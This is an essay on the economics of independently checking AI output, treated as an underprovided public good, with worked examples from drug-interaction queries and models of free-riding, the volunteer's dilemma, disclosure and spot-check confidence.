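# Independent Verification Capacity as an Underprovided Public Good

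## What verification capacity is and in what sense it is a public good

Verification capacity is the people, skills, tools, access and money that let someone find out whether a claim is true. AI systems now produce large volumes of medical answers, research papers, computer code and statements about their own safety, and anyone who wants to rely on these has to know which are right. Some economists and policy researchers expect societies to spend too little on checking, because it resembles a public good. One person can use a public good without using it up, and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. Clean air is the usual example. Everyone who benefits can leave others to pay, and if enough people do so, too little of the good is provided even though they all want it.

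### Checking one answer

A doctor in Germany had a 42-year-old leukaemia patient who was taking two cancer drugs, ponatinib and asciminib, and now needed treatment for gastritis. The doctor needed to know whether pantoprazole, a common acid reducer, would interfere with them. Suppose a chatbot tells the many doctors and patients who ask this question that acid reducers weaken this whole class of cancer drugs. The answer sounds informed, and it is true of some drugs in the class, such as erlotinib and dasatinib, but acid reducers don't weaken ponatinib or asciminib enough to matter for treatment.

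*Clinical‐Pharmacological Drug Information Center of Hannover Medical School* (Heck, Stichtenoth and colleagues, 2026) prints the centre's reply to a doctor about taking acid reducers with ponatinib or asciminib. According to ponatinib's official product document, a strong acid reducer lowers the drug's peak concentration by about 25% but leaves total exposure unchanged. The asciminib document did not cover the interaction, so the staff used a study of a related acid reducer, in which asciminib's peak concentration fell by about 9% and total exposure did not change significantly.

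Two senior physicians, a resident and a clinical pharmacist run the centre. The resident or the pharmacist asks for missing details about the patient, searches product documents, databases, textbooks and interaction software, and writes a reply. A senior physician reviews and countersigns it, and the doctor receives the reply within one to three workdays. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) divides the checking of a scientific paper into much the same steps: find the central claims, locate the evidence for each, identify the unstated assumptions, and test whether the evidence supports the claims the author bases on it.

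Other people could check the chatbot's reply with less effort but less certainty. The patient can hardly check it, and may not learn the truth even after taking the tablets, which makes the reply what economists call a credence good. A ward doctor can look up the drugs in an interaction database, if the hospital has one. A pharmacist on an advice line might settle an easy question in half an hour, though *Evaluating the Utility of a Statewide Pharmacist-Led Psychotropic Medicines Information Service* found that pharmacists often uncovered further risks behind questions that looked simple.

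Checking many answers at once takes more organisation. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) took the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients at a Turkish teaching hospital, had an intensivist and a clinical pharmacist verify each list, and asked ChatGPT-5 to report only major or contraindicated interactions. They then compared its output with UpToDate, a reference database that grades interactions by rule. Of the 726 alerts, 349 were for combinations with no interaction listed in UpToDate, and only 80 fell into UpToDate's two most serious grades. UpToDate may miss real interactions, so some of the 349 could be correct. Finding out would require a literature search for each, like those the Hannover staff do. The Hannover centre received 438 queries in 33 months, about 13 a month, so 349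 more would equal over two years of its usual intake, though the staff might be able to handle more queries than they receive.

Most of the people who benefit from such work have no connection to those who do it. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports that Jessica Bergsbaken, a pharmacist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and her colleagues tested OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. They found mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medication, and when asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarized research that did not apply. The company claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians use the tool. If so, several hundred thousand doctors can act on the warning, as can their patients, the company and its competitors, without having to pay for the study.

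### What makes a check independent

A check is independent if the person doing it does not depend on the maker of the claim for pay, data or methods. Each kind of independence can fail separately. A pharmacist paid by a chatbot company to check its answers may know the subject and still have reason to be lenient. A university team that is paid independently but uses only test questions chosen by the company can confirm only what those questions cover. A doctor who checks the chatbot's answer with a second chatbot does not depend on the company for pay or data, but the two systems may make the same mistake if they learned from similar text.

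In practice, independence comes in degrees. The Turkish team used its own hospital's patient records and a rule-based database, so its data and standard of comparison were independent of OpenAI. But it relied on OpenAI's commercial interface to reach ChatGPT-5. The researchers could not see the exact internal version, so they could not confirm that the same model answered throughout the two weeks of testing. Even a checker with enough money and training can depend on the maker for access to what it is checking.

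### The result of a check and the capacity to make one

The Hannover finding about pantoprazole is a few sentences long. Once it is written down, a thousand doctors can use it as easily as one, and each extra copy costs almost nothing. The ability to produce the next such finding can't be copied or shared in this way. It consists of trained people, instruments, access and records, and the pharmacist can't spend the same hour on two questions.

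Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, make the same division for AI safety as a whole. They argue that knowledge from safety research often behaves like a public good, while the specialised talent, computing infrastructure and funding behind it are both rival (one user's share reduces another's) and excludable. Separating the two clears up much of the confusion about whether "verification" is a public good. Published results come close to being public goods, but the capacity to produce them is mostly an ordinary private resource. Its supply is a concern because the results are so easy to copy.

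Verification capacity also declines without upkeep. One example is the expertise of staff at US poison control centres, which give anyone free telephone advice at any hour. According to *A survey of poison control centers worldwide*, staff seeking certification had to log at least 2,000 hours of calls within twelve months and pass an examination. They then had to continue their education and sit a new examination every seven years, presumably because their skills would otherwise fade. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) likewise treats human expertise as a stock that people build up through routine work and that shrinks when that work goes elsewhere.

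Records are also part of the stock of verification capacity. *AI chatbots ‘insufficient’ source for meds info* (Paola, 2026) describes a study that compared answers from Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini with peer-reviewed answers from the specialist pharmacists of a medicines information service. The chatbots' answers were less accurate and less complete, though most carried a low risk of harm. The comparison required trustworthy answers, and the service's pharmacists were the people who could supply them.

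Results also go out of date, and faster in AI than in most fields. Ceylan and colleagues queried the model in September 2025 and published in September 2026. A finding about a drug stays useful as long as doctors prescribe it, but a finding about a chatbot may no longer hold once the company changes the model. Paying for a single study therefore buys less than it seems to, and much of the value comes from having people ready to repeat the test.

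### Free-riding and a check that costs $500

Economists sort goods by whether use is rival and whether the supplier can exclude non-payers. The four combinations all occur in checking.

| | Supplier can exclude non-payers | Supplier cannot easily exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | Private good: an hour of a pharmacist's time | Common good: the staff of a free advice line, whom any caller can occupy |
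| **One person's use leaves as much for others** | Club good: a subscription database of drug interactions | Public good: a published finding that a chatbot gives a wrong dose |

An example of the public good in the last cell is a check on a chatbot's answer about a drug interaction. The chatbot has given 1,000 people the same answer, and each would gain $2 from knowing whether it is right. A pharmacist can check it for $500. The check is worth doing because the gains total $2,000, which is $1,500 more than it costs. But any one user who ordered it alone would pay $500 for a $2 benefit, so nobody orders it.

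The private return on an activity is the part of its benefit that goes to the person who pays, here $2. The social return is the benefit to everyone, here $2,000. In general, if *n* users each gain *b* from a check that costs *c*, the check is worth doing when *n* × *b* is greater than *c*, but a user acting alone pays only when *b* is greater than *c*. Any check that meets the first condition but not the second may not get done.

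If users split the bill at 50 cents each, every user comes out $1.50 ahead. But a user who keeps her 50 cents can still read the result if the others pay, which leaves her $2 ahead. Using the result of a check while leaving others to pay for it is called free-riding. Blomquist and colleagues expect it of companies and governments too, which may underinvest in safety because they can benefit from what others spend. Formal models show how much checking still gets done when everyone reasons this way.

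The outcome depends on how the benefit is spread. If one of the users were a hospital that stood to gain $600, it would buy the check and the other 999 would get it free. The most expensive arrangement would be for users to keep the result secret from one another, since 1,000 users who each hired a pharmacist would spend $500,000 to learn one fact. Ma describes something similar in science, where every reader who wants to verify a paper has to reconstruct its argument, which is work the author could have done once.

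### Where the label fits badly

The owner of a test result can often keep it from others. A developer that finds a dangerous answer while testing its own chatbot can repair the fault and tell nobody. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hoard their libraries of rare failures as a competitive advantage, so that one company repeats errors another has already found. They also advise investors to buy into such libraries, which they consider defensible. Both the prediction and the advice are reasonable, but they concern a good that is profitable to own. Hoarding stops others from using results that already exist, which is a different problem from checks not being done because nobody pays for them.

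Subscriptions exclude people in a more ordinary way. The Turkish researchers reached UpToDate, a subscription product, through their hospital's membership. *Potentially Clinically Relevant Drug–Drug Interactions in Oncology Patients Receiving Chronic Opioid Therapy* screened cancer patients' prescriptions. Its researchers could use the interaction databases Medscape and Lexicomp, but their institution did not have access to Micromedex and Drugs.com, which they considered valuable.

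Charging for results does pay for checks, but it can exclude people who would benefit from them. Suppose, in a variation on the example, that half of the 1,000 users value the result at $3 and half at $1, so that the total is still $2,000, and that a seller can keep non-payers out. She would take in $1,000 at a price of $1, when everyone buys, and $1,500 at $3, when only half do, so she charges $3. That covers the $500 cost of the check, but 500 people go without a result that is worth $1 to each of them and would have cost nothing to share.

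Access to a model's internals is excludable because the developer alone decides who may inspect the model's parameters, training data or usage logs, and can admit one evaluator while refusing another. Users could overcome free-riding, collect their $500 and still learn nothing if the answer depended on something only the developer can see. More money does not fix that kind of shortage unless a rule or contract also gives evaluators access.

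Another, less obvious limit is that some results are of little use beyond the case that was checked. In Hannover 85% of the queries concerned a particular patient, with that patient's other illnesses and drugs. Some of the replies, such as the one about pantoprazole, are still useful to other doctors, but a reply that depends on one man's liver values is close to a private good. Checks of chatbot answers have a similar limit because the answers vary with the wording of the question. In a study published in BMJ Open, researchers put 250 health questions to five chatbots and had two experts rate every answer. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice* reports that the experts judged 32% of answers to open-ended questions highly problematic, against 7% for closed ones. The prompts were meant to mislead and the models were free versions from February 2025, so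 these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use today. The gap between the two kinds of question still matters for checking, because a verified answer to one phrasing is weak evidence about the answer to another.

### Scarce or underprovided

Checking is scarce if it costs something and not everyone who wants it gets it, which is true of nearly everything useful. Underprovided is a stronger claim. It means that some checks do not take place even though their benefits to all users together would exceed their cost, or that people let the capacity for those checks run down.

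Evidence that verification is scarce does not show that it is underprovided. OpenAI has said that more than 200 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds*. Pharmacists could never review all those answers, but they would not need to, because one good result can serve everyone who asks the same question. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a 2026 review of research on AI as a source of advice about medicines, counted five studies that directly assessed accuracy and five more that assessed accuracy together with completeness. That is few for such a widely used technology, but the count does not show whether another study would be worth its cost.

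Because the benefits of verification knowledge and tools spill over to people who do not pay, Catalini and colleagues conclude that the market underprovides both. The inference is sound if two empirical conditions hold: the spillovers are large, and no hospital, insurer, developer or government already has enough at stake to pay.

Better evidence would come from changes in who pays. If a government or an industry levy begins to fund checks that no single user would buy, and catching the errors is worth more than the checks cost, then there was a shortfall. The same conclusion follows if a checker closes for reasons unrelated to the quality of what it checked, and the losses that follow exceed its old budget. Examples of costly errors that a cheap test would have caught are weaker evidence, because they come to light only after the harm, when everybody knows where to look. The claim that verification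 is underprovided would be weaker if new money mostly duplicated existing checks or paid for reports that nobody acted on.

Verification capacity may be underprovided for three reasons. Free-riding would leave worthwhile checks unfunded, as it does among the 1,000 users. The return to expertise may fall as AI improves, so that fewer people spend years learning to catch the errors that remain. Checkers who rely on the same models may also be wrong about the same items, which is called correlated error, and a second opinion would then add less than buyers would expect from its price.

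No single kind of evidence answers every question about verification capacity. Economic models can show what the free-riding argument assumes and whether its conclusion follows, but not how large the effect is. Laboratory experiments let researchers watch who pays to check when the stakes and the truth are known. Tests of AI systems can measure directly how often two models make the same mistake, and records of deployed use show whether human checkers keep up with the volume that reaches them. The best sources on what a checker is worth in the world at large are natural experiments, in which some places lose or gain a checker for outside reasons and others do not, and field experiments, in which researchers arrange the change themselves. Institutional histories cover far longer periods and record who actually paid, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell what would have happened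 if nobody had.

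## Economic models of free-riding on other people's checks

The 1,000 users who would each gain $2 from a $500 check face a yes-or-no decision about one answer. A chatbot gives many answers, so they also need a rule for when to stop checking. The economist Paul Samuelson supplied one in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), which he described as a mathematical version of a theory going back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. The rule is to add up what one more check is worth to every user, and to go on checking until that sum has fallen to the cost of the check. In symbols, the best number of checks *k* satisfies

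*MB*₁(*k*) + *MB*₂(*k*) + … + *MB*ₙ(*k*) = *MC*(*k*)

where *MB*₁ is the marginal benefit to the first user (what one more check is worth to her), and *MC* is the marginal cost. The benefits add up because everyone uses the same check.

Suppose the users start with the most common question. The first check is worth $2 to each of them, and every further check is worth 25 cents less than the one before. The seventh is worth 50 cents to each user and $500 to all of them together, which is what it costs, so they should stop after that one.

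Applying the rule requires knowing what the checks are worth to users, who have reason to understate this if their answers determine their share of the bill. It also requires raising the money. *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom, 1993) states the rule for taxes that do not distort people's choices, and adds that real taxes do. If raising a dollar cost the economy $1.30, a $500 check would have to be worth at least $650, and the users should stop after the sixth check.

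### When one person would pay

Many checks cost far less than $500. Suppose ten doctors in a hospital have read the same chatbot answer about some drugs. Any of them could look up the drugs in a database and tell the others. This would take $10 worth of her time, and knowing the truth is worth $50 to each doctor. A doctor on her own would look it up, but with nine colleagues who might do it, she would rather wait for one of them.

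The sociologist Diekmann (1985) analysed this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. A doctor should look up the drugs only if nobody else will. If the doctors cannot talk and nothing distinguishes them, the only equilibrium in which they all behave alike is one where each decides at random whether to look them up.

Let *q* be the probability that a doctor abstains, *b* the benefit and *c* the cost. Looking up the drugs gives her *b* − *c* for certain. Abstaining gives her *b* unless all *n* − 1 colleagues abstain too, so it is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)) on average. She will leave the choice to chance only if the two are equal, since otherwise she would simply take the better one. Setting them equal gives

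*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1))

and the probability that all *n* doctors abstain is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). For the doctors *c*/*b* is 0.2, and the results are as follows.

| Group size | Chance that a given person checks | Chance that nobody checks | Chance that two or more people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 51% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.16% | 20% | 48% |

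A larger group is more likely to end up with no check, though the chance never exceeds *c*/*b*. About half the time, two or more people look up the same fact. Each doctor can expect to gain $40, the same amount she could have guaranteed by looking up the drugs herself. Together the ten doctors gain $400, whereas a single shared lookup would have left them with $490, so free-riding uses up the entire $90 they could have saved by sharing.

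### One refutation can serve everyone

The dilemma arises because one person's effort is enough. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) classified public goods by how individual contributions combine. Economists had usually assumed that contributions add up, as donations to a fund do. A flood wall is a weakest-link good, for which only the smallest contribution counts, because the wall is only as good as its lowest stretch. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts.

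A refutation is close to a best-shot good. Once a mathematician has found a counterexample to a claimed theorem, anyone can read it, and weaker attempts add nothing. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free-riding to be worst for best-shot goods and mildest for weakest-link goods, and their experiments confirmed this when subjects contributed in turn.

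No single test can prove that a chatbot never recommends a dangerous dose, so confidence in that claim depends on how many cases people have tried in total without finding a counterexample. Software built from hundreds of components is closer to a weakest-link good, because an attacker needs only one component that nobody examined.

When one good check is enough, a group can avoid the dilemma by naming who will do it. If everyone knows that the resident on duty looks up drug interactions, no other doctor gains by doing so too. The resident knows that nobody else will and still prefers to spend $10 to gain $50, so the arrangement needs no enforcement. In *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, Myatt and Wallace find one such equilibrium for each of the *n* possible volunteers and show that a group may settle on someone for whom the task is relatively expensive. Diekmann could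 give a definitive account of what a rational player should do only when the players can communicate freely.

Appointing a checker does not by itself solve the problem of the $500 check, because no single user gains enough from the check to do it willingly. The others have to pay the checker. Relying on a single checker also means that any mistake is passed on to the whole group.

Groups in the laboratory do better than the formula implies. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, varied group size and found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to end up without a volunteer, which contradicts the theory. They could explain this by adding some randomness to people's choices in the model. A little randomness has a large effect in a big group. If each of 1,000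 people independently checks at random 1% of the time, the chance that nobody checks is below one in 20,000.

Some people also want to be the one who helps. In an experiment described in *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017), all but one member of each group received $10, and any of them could give up $1 or $4 to help the one who had received nothing. Between 15% and 36% of subjects acted as though they preferred to be the one who helped. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and earned public recognition, and lowest when it cost $4 and was anonymous. Even at 15%, a random group of 100 would almost certainly include such a person, though a group of ten would have none about a fifth of the time. The paper uses such people to explain the success of Wikipedia and of the Linux operating system, to which more than 12,000 unpaid programmers have contributed.

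They make an exception for tasks that need widespread participation, and checking AI output may be one of them. One willing pharmacist can settle the question about pantoprazole for everybody, but when there are thousands of different answers, each needs its own check. Giving up $4 also takes no skill, unlike the fact-checking in other group experiments.

### Information that pays too little or too much

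Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), asked why anyone pays for information that others can get for free. In their model, some traders pay to learn about a share's prospects, and the rest try to infer what those traders know from its price. If the price revealed everything, the traders who paid would do no better than the others, so nobody would pay. But then the price would reveal nothing, and a trader who did pay would profit. The market can settle only when random influences partly hide what the informed traders know, so that their advantage just covers what they spent.

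Much the same holds for AI answers. Suppose a wrong answer costs a user $500, and a $10 check always catches it. If 2% of answers are wrong, a check is worth 2% of $500, or $10, so the user breaks even, and below 2% she has no reason to check. If corrections came only from users' own checks, errors would accumulate until checking was worth its cost again, so the error rate could not stay much below 2%. Unlike a trader, who can profit from what she has learned, a doctor who corrects a chatbot earns nothing from the people who later use it.

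Jack Hirshleifer had already described the opposite problem, too much checking, in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). Suppose a company will admit on Friday that its AI diagnostic tool failed a trial, and its shares will then fall from $100 to $60. An analyst who finds out on Thursday can borrow 100,000 shares, sell them, and buy them back after the fall, making $4 million at the expense of the people who bought from her. If nobody uses the tool differently in the meantime, learning the news a day early produces nothing of value, yet she would pay up to $4 million for it, and so might several competitors.

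Her work does have social value if hospitals stop using the tool on Thursday, but that value has no fixed relation to her profit. Hirshleifer also pointed out that early information can do harm by making insurance impossible. Ten hospitals that do not know which of them has bought a faulty system can agree to share the loss. Once a test identifies that hospital, the other nine have no reason to share it.

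The free-riding argument therefore applies best to results like the one about pantoprazole, which help many people a little and give nobody anything to trade on. It is weaker for claims that affect a share price.

### When neighbours' checking encourages one's own

In the volunteer's dilemma, one person's check makes another's less worthwhile. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, assume that it makes another's check more worthwhile. In their model people pass information through a network, while AI systems supply part of that information and retrain on what circulates. Each person decides how much effort to put into checking. Effort brings her a basic benefit from accuracy and a further benefit that grows with her neighbours' effort. Its cost rises ever more steeply, and AI content reduces the return, more so when there is more of it or it is less accurate. In equilibrium

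checking effort = (value of accuracy − drag from AI content) ÷ (cost of effort − encouragement from neighbours)

provided that encouragement is smaller than cost. Suppose the value of accuracy and the cost of effort are both 1 and the drag is 0.2. Without encouragement, effort is 0.8, and with encouragement of 0.5 it doubles to 1.6. If the AI content then becomes twice as inaccurate, effort falls to 1.2. Bos and Bosi also conclude that more central people check more. But they assume that each person's attention to others adds up to the same total, and with that assumption their formula gives everyone the same effort.

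When people check less, errors circulate longer and more of them return to AI systems through retraining. If this feedback is strong enough, errors grow without limit. Bos and Bosi therefore argue that regulators should filter AI content before it spreads, and more strictly where people check less.

The model assumes the encouragement, so it cannot show that the encouragement exists. It seems plausible in a department where colleagues expect one another to produce sources. Where neighbours just pass on what they have found, each person would check less as the others checked more, and free-riding would return. The drag from AI content is also open to question. Bos and Bosi reason that poor AI content makes checking slower and less reliably rewarding, but in the example of the $10 check, more errors make checking more valuable. Perhaps people check more as errors become common, until they give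 up on the source.

### How cheaper checks can reduce disclosure

A company that knows its audience can check may change what it publishes. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) models a company that wants people to accept its product and chooses a public test before it knows the result. More revealing tests cost the company more. After seeing the result, each member of the audience can pay to learn the truth before accepting or rejecting the product, and the cost of learning it differs from person to person.

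In an example that satisfies their conditions, a product has a 10% chance of being good. People accept it if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good, and a wrong decision costs them 1. Their checking costs are initially spread evenly between 0 and 1.25. The company then does best with a test that proves the product bad 80% of the time and otherwise leaves people thinking it is 50% likely to be good. If checking costs fall to between 0 and 0.5, the company does best by publishing no test.

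| Averages for the audience | Expensive checks | Cheap checks |
|---|---|---|
| People who check | 8% | 20% |
| People who end up certain of the truth | 88% | 20% |
| Loss from wrong decisions and checking | 0.08 | 0.09 |

People check two and a half times as often, but most of them now know less, and on average they are slightly worse off. The company withdraws the test because it no longer wins over enough people to cover its cost. If the whole audience accepts, the company's payoff is 1, and the test costs it 0.12. When checks are expensive, the test wins over 16% of the audience on average, which more than covers this cost. When checks are cheap, more people discover that a product with a favourable result is bad, so the test wins over only 10%. With no test, the company still wins over the 2% who check for themselves and find the product good. Its payoff after costs falls from about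 0.04 to about 0.02, so the company is worse off too.

This outcome depends on the test being costly for the company. Lukyanov and Safaryan find that if testing is cheap and everyone has the same threshold for accepting the product, cheaper checks lead the company to disclose at least as much as before. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the cost of checking has no effect on disclosure.

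In this model, people's findings can also spread to the rest of the audience, so each person checks less. The audience may be less well informed as a result, but people are better off on average because they spend less on checking. If findings reach everyone, almost everyone in a very large audience learns the truth, the opposite of the result in the volunteer's dilemma. The ten doctors all face the same $10 cost, whereas checking costs in this model go down to zero, so a large crowd will include somebody who can check almost for free. For example, if each person would check half the time when acting alone, the chance that nobody checks is about 23% in a group of ten and under 1% in a group of 1,000. The result may not hold if every check has some minimum cost, as a literature search does.

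### Public ground truth and subsidized audits

Catalini and colleagues want governments to pay for the parts of verification that many people can reuse. They argue that a library of rare failures and known outcomes, which they call verification-grade ground truth, has features of a natural monopoly. It is expensive to assemble and cheap to copy, so one complete library costs society less than several partial ones. They propose public funding for certified datasets, registries of outcomes in each sector, and standard evaluation tools. They would also require common formats for audits and incident reports, so that firms can learn from each other's failures, and subsidize a corps of independent auditors to test widely used systems continuously and publish the results.

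They expect the cost of AI output to fall much faster than the cost of human checking, and they expect automation to remove the junior work through which checkers learn. Those changes would make their case for public funding more urgent, but the spillovers would be a reason for it anyway. A shared dataset lowers the cost of every later check, so its benefits add up across users, as in Samuelson's condition. A government would need to estimate those benefits to set a budget for the proposals.

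Catalini and colleagues also want companies that deploy AI to bear the expected cost of the harm it does. If a chatbot's maker owed each of its 1,000 users the $2 they lose without a check, it would face a bill of $2,000 and would buy the $500 check. But the maker would choose and pay the checker, so liability cannot replace independent audits. Catalini and colleagues concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks, and they would first make incident reporting standard so that insurers can price the rest.

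In the disclosure model, the form of the subsidy appears to matter. Free datasets and tools make it cheaper for people to check for themselves, while published audits spread the findings of existing checks. Lukyanov and Safaryan identify conditions under which cheaper checking leads a company to disclose less and wider sharing leads it to disclose more, though they prove this only for small amounts of sharing. A government that subsidized checking tools could guard against the loss of disclosure by requiring developers to publish their test results.

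### What the models can establish

One valid model in which cheaper checking leaves everyone worse off is enough to show that cheaper checking does not always help, but it cannot show how often this happens. That requires measuring how much checking costs vary from person to person, whether people check more or less when their colleagues do, and how developers respond when outsiders can test their claims. Changing any of these can reverse a model's conclusion. Even a correctly derived model can predict badly, as the volunteer's dilemma did for large groups.

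Most of these models also assume that a check is correct and that others can tell. A patient who reads the finding about pantoprazole cannot tell whether the literature search behind it was careful, so the check is itself a credence good. Someone has to verify the check too, and everyone who relies on it would again prefer to leave that work to others.

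## Models of cheap claims, costly checks and the falling return to expertise

Most models of free-riding take the number of claims as given. AI raises that number because it has made plausible text far easier to write without making it equally easier to check. The imbalance is older than AI. In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini remarked that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. He had not measured this, and the ratio surely varies, but according to Ma the imbalance matters because the effort of writing used to work as a filter.

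Suppose a publication is worth $2,000 to whoever gets it. A careful author has a 60% chance of acceptance, and a paper mill, a business that sells fabricated papers, has a 10% chance. A submission is then worth $1,200 to the author and $200 to the mill. If a plausible manuscript costs $1,000 to produce, only the careful author submits one, but if it costs $20, both do, and the mill can submit dozens. The referees may be as good as before, but they now also receive the mill's papers, which used to be too expensive to produce.

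Checking one of those papers still means finding its claims, evidence and assumptions, and testing whether the evidence supports the claims. The abstract and conclusion may word a claim differently, and a paper on a chatbot's advice about medicines may rely on an unstated assumption that the test questions resemble what patients ask. A specialist can often form a first judgment of a paper's novelty and importance from the abstract, but Ma argues that there is no such shortcut for judging its validity. An AI system can also produce the prose without having worked out an argument, so the reader may be trying to reconstruct an argument that doesn't exist.

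Ma proposes that authors publish a map of the argument with each paper to spare readers this work. An AI system could probably write a plausible map too, and readers would still have to test its links. Ma also doubts that better AI will restore the balance, because a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while a better checker still has to work through each one. Whether checking keeps up then depends on how quickly the effort needed to produce a paper falls compared with the effort needed to check one.

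### Who gets checked when writing is cheap

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models a field whose readers have limited attention. Each author has a reputation ρ, the probability that her paper is correct. Using a correct paper is worth *V* to a reader, using an incorrect one costs *D*, and a check costs *c* and always reveals the truth. The reader has three options for each paper:

- ignoring it, which is worth 0
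- trusting it, which is worth ρ*V* − (1 − ρ)*D* on average
- checking it and using it only if it is correct, which is worth ρ*V* − *c*

Checking is better than ignoring if ρ is above *c*/*V*, and better than trusting if ρ is below 1 − *c*/*D*. Readers therefore ignore authors below the first cutoff, trust those above the second, and check those in between. With *V* = 1, *D* = 2 and *c* = 0.2, they check authors with reputations between 0.2 and 0.9. For an author at 0.6, trusting loses 0.2 on average, while checking gains 0.4. For an author at 0.95, trusting gains 0.85 and checking gains 0.75, so readers trust her without checking.

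The field has a fixed amount of attention, and *c* is the value of the attention that one check uses. When writing becomes easier, authors write more papers, more papers compete for attention, and *c* rises. The table follows Kuhle's example, in which reputations are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an author gains as much from having a paper used as from having written it. The table starts at the point where readers have just enough attention to check every paper.

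| Fall in the cost of writing | Cost of a check (*c*) | Reputations that readers check | Share of papers they check | Share of the papers they use that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 to 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 28% | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 73% | 1% |
| 73% | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 29% | 8% |
| 100% | 2/3 | none | 0% | 17% |

When writing a paper takes no effort, readers trust every author whose chance of being right is above 2/3 and ignore the rest. One in six of the papers they use is wrong, and one in three of the papers they ignore is right.

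Kuhle compares this with an experiment by Huber and colleagues, who sent referees a paper by a Nobel laureate and a junior co-author. When the paper listed only the laureate, 23% of referees recommended rejection, compared with 65% when it listed only the junior author and 48% when it was anonymous. These figures cover only referees who reviewed the paper, so they don't show whether reputation decides which papers get reviewed at all.

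AI can also widen the range of authors whom readers check if it reduces the attention needed for each check proportionally more than the cost of writing. In Kuhle's example, readers initially check authors between about 0.35 and 0.82. Once AI has halved the cost of writing and cut the attention per check to a quarter, readers can check everyone. Readers could also ask an AI to summarize the literature, though Kuhle finds that the summaries repeat the AI's errors once enough papers share them.

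The model holds the amount of attention fixed, so it shows that checking becomes scarce but not that it is underprovided. But *c* also measures what one more check would be worth to the field. If *c* has risen to 0.5 and another referee would do the check for 0.3, but nobody pays her, then checking is underprovided. The shortage could also be worse than in the model, which treats the field as a single reader whose checks serve everyone. Real readers may repeat each other's checks or wait for someone else to do them.

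Reputation is another weak point. Kuhle suggests that it could come from work published before AI made writing easy. That reputation becomes less informative as authors change how they work, and readers who no longer check a trusted author's work have few chances to notice.

### What a passed spot check is worth

A reader who does check a long document will often check only part of it. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much confidence a passed spot check should give. A document has *n* claims, and the reader checks *b* of them at random. The document is either reliable, with no false claims, or unreliable, with *f* false claims. An unreliable document passes if the sample misses every false claim. The probability of this, *q*, is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from the true ones divided by the number of ways to choose *b* from all *n*. If the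 reader initially thinks that the document has a probability *p* of being reliable, then after a pass the probability is

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

Suppose *p* is 50%, an unreliable document has two false claims, and the reader checks five.

| Claims in the document | Chance that an unreliable document passes | Chance that a document that passed is reliable | Checks needed to raise this to 80% |
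|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 |

With 80 claims, five successful checks raise the reader's confidence only from 50% to 53%. If accepting an unreliable document harms her twice as much as accepting a reliable one benefits her, she should accept only if her confidence is at least two-thirds. Five successful checks therefore justify accepting the 10-claim document but not the 20-claim one. This means a writer can make a document harder to check by adding true statements, which AI makes easy to do.

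Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on documents they assembled from FEVEROUS, a public dataset of claims labeled by whether the evidence supports them. The results closely matched the formula. Their simulated checker just read the correct labels, so the test confirms the arithmetic but does not show how well people or AI checkers perform on real documents. A knowledgeable checker could also do better than random sampling by first checking the claims where an error would do the most harm, such as the doses in a medical summary.

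The effect is much weaker if longer documents contain more errors. When a fifth of the claims in an unreliable document are false, increasing document length from 10 to 80 claims lowers confidence after five checks only from 82% to 76%. The calculation also counts a document as unreliable if it contains any false claim. That suits a proof or a computer program, which one error can ruin, but a reader who wants a single fact from a reference work is better off with two errors among 80 claims than two among 10.

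### How better advice can shrink common knowledge

Going straight to the doses takes expertise, which people build partly by working on problems that AI can now solve for them. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens to a community's knowledge when people stop doing that work. The model covers learning in general, but checkers draw on the same shared knowledge.

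A doctor who works out whether an acid reducer will interfere with her patient's cancer drug learns something about this patient and something about the drugs. Acemoglu and colleagues call the first context-specific knowledge and the second general knowledge. They assume that a good decision needs both, and that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. She makes the effort for her patient's sake. Her small contribution to general knowledge benefits later doctors but does not affect her choice.

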